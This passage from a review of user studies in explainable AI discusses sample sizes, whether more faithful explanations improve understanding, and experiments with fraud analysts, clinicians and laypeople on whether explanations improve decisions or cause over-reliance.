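Participants should resemble the intended users. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts. This is appropriate for explanations that a bank sends to its customers, though computer science students would still be the wrong sample because they may already know how such explanations work. If a tool is meant for doctors, a study of laypeople leaves open whether its explanations help doctors. Rong and colleagues describe one experiment in which explanations improved novices' performance but worsened experts'. The survey recommends testing participants' knowledge instead of relying on their own ratings of it, and repeating studies with different groups.

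Stakes are harder to reproduce. Following bad advice in an online study costs a participant a few cents at most, while a wrong diagnosis can kill a patient. Researchers usually pay a bonus for correct answers, but its design affects how hard participants try. In a pilot of the chess study, participants earned a bonus only for puzzles they solved without error, and they stopped trying after making a mistake. Shymanski and colleagues then changed the rule so that each mistake cost 20% of the bonus. Stumpf and colleagues suggest comparing how people use a system at different stakes, for example to choose a film and to diagnose a life-threatening illness.

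### Sample size and over-generalisation

A study can do all of this and still be too small to detect a realistic effect. Suppose a new explanation lowers over-reliance from 40% to 30%. Researchers need about 360 decisions about wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If the AI is wrong in a fifth of cases, each group has to make about 1,800 decisions in total. The number is higher when each person makes several decisions, because these provide less information than the same number of decisions by different people. Detecting a rise from 40% to 80%, as in the worked example, would take only about 25 decisions about wrong advice per group, but effects that large are unusual.

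This kind of calculation, called a power analysis, is rare in the field. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. They counted any reason given for the sample size, including a limited budget or consistency with earlier work, but found none in 88.2% of the papers. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 88.1% reported no power analysis. Samples tended to be larger in the papers that gave a reason for their size.

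A small study can still be useful if its conclusions are modest, but Peters and Carman found that 68.2% of the papers drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general. One example was "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations", a claim the researchers could have limited to their participants. Of the 152 papers on lay users, 70.4% showed no sign that the researchers had asked participants about their technical background, so some of the participants may have been programmers.

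The 68.2% figure probably exaggerates the problem. A single present-tense sentence could put a paper in this category even if its other sentences were properly limited, so the figure partly reflects writing style. In quantitative studies, the link between broad conclusions and larger samples fell just short of significance (p = 0.061), and it became significant when Peters and Carman excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = 0.027). Researchers whose papers passed peer review may therefore be matching their claims to their evidence somewhat better than the 68.2% suggests. The finding about missing sample-size justifications is more solid, because readers can check for them without judging the tone of a sentence.

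Preregistration guards against researchers choosing which measure to emphasise after they see the results. Before collecting data, they publish their hypotheses, measures, number of participants and rules for excluding people. If an explanation has no effect and researchers test it on six unrelated measures at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one shows a significant effect is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Emphasising that measure would make the explanation appear to work. A preregistered study has to report the measure that the researchers named at the start.

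### The objection from cost

Critics can fairly object that few research groups could meet this standard. Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, and some studies reviewed by Rong and colleagues had only five radiologists or fourteen medical professionals. Experiments with people also need ethical approval. According to the healthcare review, researchers usually leave user studies until a system is nearly finished because of the time and money involved. Buçinca and colleagues concede that realistic experiments could slow innovation, and call for cheaper tests that correctly predict how a system will perform in real use.

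As in drug research, researchers can run inexpensive tests first and skip the expensive study for any explanation that fails them. Groups that can't afford a large study can still make a smaller claim. Several of the missing safeguards also take almost no effort. Preregistration takes a few hours, a placebo needs no new software, and asking participants about their background adds a minute.

The results of an expensive study may also be hard to generalise. An experiment about fat in food provides little evidence about loan officers, and a result from one hospital may not hold in the next. Functional tests have the same problem, since a method's faithfulness can differ greatly between datasets. Peters and Carman recommend that papers state explicitly to whom their results apply, although this doesn't make the results apply more widely.

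Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a more ambitious solution, a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell records how well the method helped people with the task. Statistical techniques could then find tasks with similar needs. Preventing medical errors at the bedside and spotting abusive posts, for instance, both involve quick decisions about single cases, so a method that works for one might work for the other. But every cell requires a study in a real application. Researchers would also need to repeat each other's experiments, and Nava Tintarev told the seminar organised by Stumpf and colleagues that few studies in explainable AI do so. The seminar aimed to design experiments that other groups could reuse, which would reduce the work of filling such a table.

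Researchers can also save money by replacing participants with models that simulate people, as Rong and colleagues suggest. Language models have since made this easy, as in the study by Mayne and colleagues.

However, a serious weakness of simulated users is that, in prediction tasks like Hong and Roth's, explanations helped language models far more than they helped people. A language model processes the whole explanation every time, while a busy loan officer may glance at the first bar of a chart and move on. If Buçinca and colleagues are right that people skip explanations to save effort, simulated users won't reproduce the behaviour that makes simplified tasks misleading. Researchers could instruct a model to act like a hurried reader, but they would need data from real hurried readers to check its accuracy.

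Simulated users are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming that they work. If a language model can't answer a loan officer's question from an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the information needed, as the SHAP chart did for the question about clearing the debt. If the model succeeds, the information is there, but only a study with loan officers can show whether they find and use it.

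## Whether more faithful explanations give better understanding

Faithfulness scores are even cheaper than simulated users. Researchers who choose between methods on the basis of such scores usually assume that a more faithful explanation gives people a better understanding of the model. Some even hope that scores could partly replace user studies, as Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*

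The assumption that more faithful explanations give better understanding can't hold for every explanation. A printout of all the numbers in a neural network is perfectly faithful, but Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that it is far too complex for a user to understand. The assumption is more reasonable when the explanations being compared have the same form and length, such as two heatmaps of one picture. If one heatmap highlights regions that the model ignored, a reader who believes it will learn a false rule, so the more faithful heatmap should teach more.

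### An experiment with known faithfulness

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this version with 200 people from the UK and the US. They made the explanations themselves instead of generating them with a real explanation method, so they knew exactly how faithful each one was.

Participants saw an unlabelled line that wandered up and down, and predicted whether an AI would assign it to class A or class B. Each line consisted of random movements plus one added feature, which was a peak in class A and a valley in class B. The feature took up 15% of the line and was hard to find by eye because the random movements produced peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that the AI had supposedly used. There was no AI, and the added feature alone determined the class.

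The heatmap showed where the feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to work out the rule. The highlighting covered the feature exactly for one group. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature, along with an irrelevant part of the line. Everyone practised predicting the AI's answers on 20 lines and saw its answer after each prediction. They then predicted its answers for 20 more lines without feedback, a forward simulation test in which guessing would be right half the time.

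| Share of the feature highlighted | Participants | Correct predictions | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% than at 100% (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2) and 16.5 points lower at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data fit anything from a drop of about 15 points to a slight gain. The researchers did not detect a further drop between 70% and 55%, and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

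Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But a steady decline would fit the data about as well. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points in the first step and 8.1 in the second, which left it only 4.4 points above guessing. A further drop of 10 points would have meant doing worse than guessing, so the researchers were unsurprisingly able to rule it out. Under either interpretation, readers needed a fairly accurate heatmap, since one that still covered 70% of the right stretch was almost useless to them.

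### Who learned the rule

The averages don't show how widely participants differed. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test lines correctly, while many of the others scored close to chance. At 70% and 55% faithfulness, nobody got more than 15 right. More faithful heatmaps therefore helped more people predict the AI well, but more than half of the group fell short of that level even with perfect ones.

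It is unclear why so many failed. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, six people in the group with perfect heatmaps described only the highlighted areas, not the line underneath. They may not have understood what the heatmap was for. A defender of faithfulness could reply that more people would have learned the rule with more than 20 practice lines. That may be true, but the group's average was already above chance by the seventh practice line, so those who learned the rule probably did so quickly.

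Accurate prediction also didn't guarantee that people could state the rule. Of the 23 who did well with perfect heatmaps, only 12 named peaks and valleys. Nine described a wrong pattern, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Perhaps some had learned the rule but couldn't put it into words, since abstract curves are hard to describe. Others may have learned how to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of how the AI decides.

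Similarly, a loan officer who correctly predicts most refusals but thinks they depend on debt alone will give applicants bad advice.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to what they had learned. At 70% and 55%, where accuracy was close to guessing, 40% and 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those who saw perfect heatmaps. Ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with perfect heatmaps (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), while most correlations in the other groups were close to zero. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but if the result holds up, satisfaction surveys are least reliable when explanations are unfaithful.

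### Comparing real explanation methods

Earlier researchers checked whether existing explanation methods with better scores helped people more. Their results look worse for the assumption but are harder to interpret.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and tested six methods that produce heatmaps. Participants studied pictures together with the model's answers, and most of them also saw heatmaps. After every five pictures, they predicted the model's answers for seven new ones, this time without heatmaps. There were three tasks:

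- **Huskies and wolves:** the model relied on the background, such as snow, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves:** the model told two plant families apart by details that non-experts don't know.
- **Foxes:** the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In the last round of the first task, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. The gains were smaller in the leaf task, and no method helped in the fox task.

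Faithfulness, which Colin and colleagues measured with the deletion test, did not explain these differences. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best faithfulness scores. But each task included only six methods, so this is weak evidence that faithfulness does harm.

Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed for foxes because they show which parts of an image the model used but not what it detected there, a weakness Rudin also criticised. They found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, as they did for the foxes. If they are right, a more faithful heatmap wouldn't have helped, because heatmaps can't show the missing information. An older result fits this explanation. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered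 more to a classifier, and they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation in a study of 166 people, nearly all of them graduates in information or communication technology. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three pictures with heatmaps. They then estimated how often the classifier recognised that kind of object and predicted which of six further pictures it would get right.

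| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result on how many of seven computed scores | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Guided Backpropagation scored best overall, including on two of the three faithfulness measures, but people did best with Grad-CAM. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust or satisfaction. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from its display, which laid colours over the original picture, while Guided Backpropagation's maps had no picture behind them.

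The researchers also checked, within each method, whether heatmaps with better faithfulness scores led to better estimates of the classifier's accuracy. Of the nine comparisons (three scores for each of three methods), two were significant in the expected direction, two were significant in the opposite direction, and five were not significant. The four significant results are doubtful because they rest on only 12 sets of heatmaps per method, and the analysis did not account for some kinds of object being harder to judge than others.

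Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues, so its good results may reflect flaws in the scores rather than faithful heatmaps. *DocXEval* (2026) also found that faithfulness scores can disagree. When it compared scores for models that interpret documents, five ranked explanations similarly, but two had no correlation with the rest.

When a method scores high on faithfulness but doesn't help people, researchers can't tell whether faithfulness didn't help them or the score failed to measure it. Baer and colleagues avoided this by setting how faithful the explanations were themselves.

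### Why pictures are a poor test

Most of these studies used photographs, which people can interpret without any explanation. Suppose participants predict how a classifier will label pictures of cats and dogs. The classifier is right 90% of the time, and participants recognise the animal 95% of the time. Someone who ignores the explanation and simply names the animal will match the classifier in

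0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

or 86% of cases, if the two make their mistakes independently. A faithful heatmap can't add much to that, and a misleading one may do little damage. The cases that test understanding are the classifier's mistakes. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which evaluates explanations of a bird classifier, makes the same distinction: a participant can identify the bird correctly and still fail to predict that the model will get it wrong.

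In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 laypeople and 11 experts to judge whether a classifier had labelled a picture correctly. They compared people's accuracy with three scores for how well a heatmap located the object, and found weak correlations at most. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM heatmaps of everyday objects, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other heatmaps and for pictures of dogs.

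People often judged the label correctly even when the heatmap had mostly missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves. The study also included heatmaps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the classifier. On everyday objects, people were right 72.1% of the time with these heatmaps, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with no heatmap. Because heatmaps containing no information about the model did about as well as real ones, the task can't show whether faithfulness matters. The three scores, including the Pointing Game, don't measure faithfulness either.

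Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing pictures so that the model is wrong in half of them, as Colin and colleagues did for huskies and foxes. Participants who simply name the animal they see then predict the model's answer correctly only 50% of the time. But they can still recognize the animals, and some will rely on that knowledge. Baer and colleagues used random lines because nobody has prior knowledge about them.

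By their account, three earlier experiments compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones and found that people performed worse with the wrong ones. The tasks were identifying birds, recognising architectural styles and solving logic puzzles. Participants could spot some of the errors, and the researchers measured how well people did with the AI's help, so the results may reflect lost trust rather than poorer understanding.

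### Evidence from text and tables

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five kinds of explanation, using text and tabular data rather than pictures. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the models' answers before and after seeing explanations. Half the time, they predicted answers to slightly altered versions of the explained cases.

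Only two of Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons showed a significant effect. LIME improved students' predictions by about 11 points on tabular data, and explanations based on a similar earlier case improved their predictions for altered cases by about 10 points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, so both findings need repeating. The confidence intervals were wide, so the other methods may also have useful effects. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

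The study didn't vary faithfulness, but one of its examples shows how a true explanation can fail. The model had judged a review positive, and a method called Anchor explained this with the rule that reviews like this one are very likely to be positive if they contain the word "bittersweet". The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule no longer applied, so it didn't indicate that the model would now call the review negative. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers about the altered review were correct.

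Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, went further by including placebo explanations. They showed 796 people bar charts explaining two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and asked which model would be more accurate. Some charts came from SHAP. Others showed the weights of two simple models, ridge and lasso regressions, so no separate explanation method could have distorted them. The placebo charts showed random numbers.

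| Source of the bars | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression's own weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression's own weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Overall, people did no better with the models' own weights than with a placebo of random bars. With SHAP, they scored about 9 points higher than with the placebo when there were 27 features, but only 3 points higher when there were 19. Without the placebo group, SHAP's 69.5% would have looked like a gain of nearly 20 points over guessing.

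Participants probably reached 60.2% with the placebo because the screen also displayed each model's error on the listing shown. Always choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in 5 of 10 cases with 19 features and 6 of 10 with 27. Participants may have done this despite instructions not to, in which case they were hardly using the charts. Choosing the more accurate model is also a different skill from predicting what a model will do. The study is better evidence that people can ignore faithful charts than that they can't learn anything from them.

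### Necessary, but not sufficient

*XALIGN* (2026) holds that faithfulness is necessary but doesn't guarantee that people can use an explanation. The second point is well supported. More than half of the participants with perfect heatmaps failed to predict the simulated AI well, and the readers Xuan and colleagues tested drew false conclusions from explanations that were faithful by design.

Whether understanding a model requires a faithful explanation depends on what counts as understanding. Faithfulness is necessary for knowing why a model decides as it does, but not always for predicting what it will decide. People can't predict a model's decisions from a heatmap that highlights the wrong place if they have no other information. But a reader who learned the misleading rules that Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote for their bail model would predict its decisions extremely well in a forward simulation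 test and still be wrong about why the model makes them.

This supports the user-focus critique. Faithfulness scores are still useful as a quick first test, but a small lead over a rival method is no evidence that people will understand the model better. The experiment with lines doesn't show what faithfulness score would be high enough either, because its percentages measure how much of a known feature the heatmap covered, and nobody knows which deletion test result would correspond to 85%.

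Two studies extend the evidence to other explanations, although both measured opinions rather than understanding. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values on 37 participants, some professional fraud analysts. Faithfulness scores poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations and compared the ratings with seven computed scores. The correlations were generally weak, and combining several scores didn't reliably help. Each counterfactual described a change that altered the model's output, so all of them were true of the model, and the scores measured other qualities, such as how few features had to change.

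The best experiment is also limited in scope. Its participants were laypeople with a degree who typically spent about 12 minutes on the study and learned one simple rule from one kind of heatmap. The errors were all of one kind, a highlighted block in slightly the wrong place, whereas real methods may scatter their errors or repeat the same one. Every participant saw heatmaps, so it is unclear whether the worst ones misled people or just didn't help them. Experts might notice an irrelevant highlight and disregard it, or they might read a familiar meaning into it and be misled more easily than laypeople.

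The simulated AI was also always right, so a faithful heatmap pointed people to both the true pattern and the basis for the AI's decisions. The two can differ when a model has learned something false or dangerous, as the pneumonia model had about asthma. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would show whether people notice a flawed rule when a faithful explanation points to it.

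## Whether explanations improve decisions

People can understand a model well without making better use of its advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles that examines whether explanations improve decisions. In the experiments, separate groups of people did a task with right and wrong answers, each group with a different amount of help.

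| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants' scores differ from one another. An effect d is easier to picture as the chance that a random person from the first group scores higher than a random person from the second:

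chance = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the formula assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. A person with advice and explanations outscores a person without help about 64% of the time, and a person with only the advice about 53% of the time. No difference would be 50%, so most of the benefit comes from the advice.

Even the 53% may be too high. In the 17 studies that Haag rated at low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and could be due to chance. It was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in the four at high risk. Without those four, the average falls to 0.07, and its interval includes zero.

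No type of explanation clearly did best. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.49). Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task. That may be right, but if fit mattered a great deal, one might expect the results to vary more than they did. When Haag removed the five most unusual estimates, the average hardly changed and most of the variation between studies disappeared. Removing outliers always reduces variation, so this is only weak evidence.

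A small benefit may not justify providing explanations, because people need time to read them and over-reliance can rise even when decisions improve on average. Experiments with professionals give a better idea of both problems.

### Fraud analysts

An online merchant uses a model that gives each purchase a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves nearly all purchases below 500 and declines those above 617, and analysts decide most of the rest. Three of these analysts took part in two experiments with past purchases.

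Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the first of these studies in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). The analysts saw only the details of the purchase, then the details and the score, and finally both with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or a similar method, TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score. The analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the details alone, 51.0% when the score was added and between 56.5% and 59.7% when they also had explanations. Explanations seemed to restore some of the accuracy lost with the score, but their advantage over the score alone was not significant.

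The experiment differed from the analysts' real work in several ways. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of the purchases that analysts normally review. The analysts had to accept or decline each purchase, whereas at work they can pass a doubtful one to a senior colleague. The researchers also counted all errors equally, although approving a fraudulent purchase usually costs the merchant more than blocking a legitimate one.

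Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, corrected all three in the second experiment. They measured the quality of decisions by the revenue that the analysts' mistakes cost the merchant:

dollar regret = 1 − (revenue from the analysts' decisions / revenue from perfect decisions)

The researchers estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the merchant $300, including the refund, the lost goods and the risk of attracting more fraud. They put the average cost of blocking a legitimate $100 purchase at $80, because half of the customers give up on the purchase and a tenth never return. They added two placebo explanations, one with random features and one with irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each condition.

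| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Passed to a senior colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 1.2% |
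| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 1.6% |

The score made the analysts much faster. Explanations did not significantly change their regret, their accuracy or how often they asked a colleague for a second opinion, but SHAP added 16 seconds per decision and TreeInterpreter 14. These times include ten minutes for each second opinion, so about 6 of SHAP's extra seconds come from slightly more requests for one. With real explanations, the analysts were also more likely to say they were sure of their decisions, by more than 10 percentage points.

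Accuracy would have been a poor measure of the analysts' decisions. An analyst who approved every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any of the seven conditions. But if fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average price, that analyst's regret would have been about 13%, also higher than in any condition. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, although its difference from the score alone could be due to chance.

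The experiment is realistic but small, with only about 75 fraudulent purchases in each condition. The analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score and about 39% with real explanations, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this drop was real. The order of the conditions is also a problem, because SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore the display.

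Neither experiment found clear evidence that explanations helped. Amarasinghe and colleagues present their result as the opposite of the earlier one, which they say found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that gain as not significant. The results did differ for the score, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second.

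In interviews afterwards, the analysts said they instead wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, and wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant details so that they could work faster.

### Clinicians and biased models

The fraud model was reasonable, but explanations might be more useful when a model has a serious fault that they can reveal, as with the pneumonia model and asthma. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

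The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were causes. They worked through two cases alone and six with a model's advice. For three of these six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

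Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the models changed this.

| | Advice only | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. The difference was about 2 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), and even the upper end would leave more than a third of the harm. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have.

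The researchers had expected clinicians to notice the fault. In one X-ray, the heatmap highlighted bones instead of the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. But a clinician had to notice the bright bones, realise that the model might be estimating age, and then decide to ignore its advice. A heatmap doesn't show what the model found in a region, which was Rudin's objection. The rule about asthma was easier to question because it was in words, and the researchers had asked doctors specifically about it.

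This study is close to the experiment that Baer and colleagues proposed, in which a faithful explanation points to a flawed rule. It is good evidence that heatmaps don't reliably protect against bias, even when trained professionals use them. However, the study was an online survey, and each clinician saw only three cases with a biased model. Clinicians who used the same model every day might eventually notice that it always highlighted bones.

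Experiments with better models have also found little benefit from heatmaps. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Jin and colleagues reanalysed data from 35 neurosurgeons, who were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with a model's prediction. With a heatmap added, accuracy was 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Every surgeon saw the heatmap last, so even this small rise could have come from looking at the scan again.

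*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result. But the participants received only correct advice, so anyone who always agreed would have scored perfectly. The study can't show whether explanations would also have made people accept wrong advice.

Other clinical studies use designs that can test whether explanations improve decisions. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors assessed six simulated intensive care patients, with AI recommendations that could be safe or unsafe. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used random explanations as a control, keeping the recommended insulin doses in ten cases but shuffling the features and contributions in the explanations without telling the doctors.

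### Explanations that don't fit the answer

Morrison and colleagues varied the quality of the advice and the explanation separately in a bird-identification experiment published in 2024. Baer and colleagues summarise the result as showing that incorrect explanations reduced accuracy, particularly among non-experts. However, an "incorrect" explanation sometimes helped.

The 136 participants each identified 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. A test at the start divided them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. For the explanation, some participants read a description of the bird, while others saw the three pictures that the model ranked as most similar. The AI was right about six of the birds and wrong about the other six, and half of the explanations in each group were incorrect. An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the AI's answer, for instance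 if all three pictures showed the species the AI had named.

Non-experts who saw pictures identified 49.3% of the birds when the explanations were correct and 36.7% when they were incorrect. With descriptions, the figures were 48.8% and 42.9%. Mismatched pictures made non-experts less likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong.

Experts responded differently when the AI was wrong. Those whose own first answer was right kept it 57% of the time after seeing mismatched pictures, but only 29% after seeing pictures that matched the AI's answer. Three matching pictures of the wrong species made the AI's answer more persuasive, while mismatched pictures were a useful warning that it might be wrong.

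The pictures came from the model's own measure of similarity, so a mismatched set may have accurately reflected that the model was confusing several species. A company that made such explanations more consistent would remove this warning of a possible error. This supports Jin and colleagues' view that explanations should be convincing only when the answer is right.

### Why explanations add so little

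Researchers have proposed three main reasons. The first is that explanations make people trust the AI more, whether or not it deserves it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had reported benefits from explanations in tasks where the AI alone was more accurate than either people alone or people working with it. In such tasks, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will improve their results.

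They therefore chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, because confidence is a simple alternative to an explanation.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence, people reached 89%, achieving complementary performance. With highlighted words as an explanation, they reached 88%. Explanations gave no significant improvement over confidence on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

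Bansal and colleagues describe this as an increase in blind trust. Perhaps people treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. The fraud experiment suggests that the content of the explanation matters too, because real explanations made the analysts more confident, while random and irrelevant features did not. But these analysts knew the subject well, and laypeople may find it harder to recognise a meaningless explanation.

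Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found less evidence of blind trust. Participants could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change this ability.

The second reason is that checking an explanation takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of a correct decision. In its simplest form, checking is worthwhile if

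chance that the AI is wrong × benefit of catching the error > effort of checking

Suppose a lender's AI is wrong in 10% of cases and catching an error is worth ten minutes of the loan officer's time. If checking always finds the error, the officer should check a case only when doing so takes less than a minute. An officer who accepts the advice without reading a complicated chart may therefore be acting sensibly.

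Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five studies with a total of 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, because following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers made explanations easier to check or paid more for correct answers. In the last study, participants valued an explanation more when it was easier to understand or when the maze was harder.

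The third reason is that many explanations give people no way to check the answer, however hard they try. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, made this argument in 2023. Anyone can check a proposed path through a maze by tracing it to see whether it reaches the exit. A SHAP chart for a loan application shows which features raised the risk score, but a loan officer can't use it to check whether the applicant will repay.

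This third reason explains some results that effort alone does not. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus to participants who labelled more than 90% of the reviews correctly. The AI was right only 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus by always following it. Participants had a reason to look for its mistakes, but explanations still didn't help. People wrote the explanations for the logic questions, and when they explained a wrong option, they argued for it. A reader could check these arguments only by working through the question.

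The reasons are compatible, and each probably applies to some tasks, but they have different remedies. If effort is the obstacle, simpler charts or higher pay could help, but neither would let a loan officer check a prediction when the explanation gives no way to do so.

### When explanations did help

The mazes are the clearest case. The task was hard, but the explanation was easy to follow and let participants see whether the answer was right. Few decisions in medicine or lending are like this, although parts of them can be. A doctor may not be able to confirm a predicted risk of death, but can quickly check whether a patient took the drug the explanation mentions.

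Explanations may also help when people can easily recognise the AI's mistakes. In the book review task, most people working alone could correctly judge the reviews that the AI got wrong. Explaining the AI's answer improved participants' accuracy on those reviews by 5% compared with showing its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants who saw several obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less, which would mean the explanations were not the only cause.

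Expertise seems to help, though not reliably. The bird experts and the AI did better together than either did alone, even when the explanations were incorrect, while non-experts saw no such gain. But the experts also abandoned most of their correct answers when three matching pictures supported a wrong answer, and the clinicians did not benefit from heatmaps that highlighted bones.

Some people use explanations to save time. When Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI, 9% mentioned using the highlighted words to read faster, and only 5% mentioned checking the AI's reasoning. A company might value faster reading, but it should measure speed directly, since the fraud analysts became slower.

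Haag's meta-analysis leaves out studies in which people learned from explanations and then worked without them. Explanations may be more useful when they teach people, as in the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, than when they support a single decision.

### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

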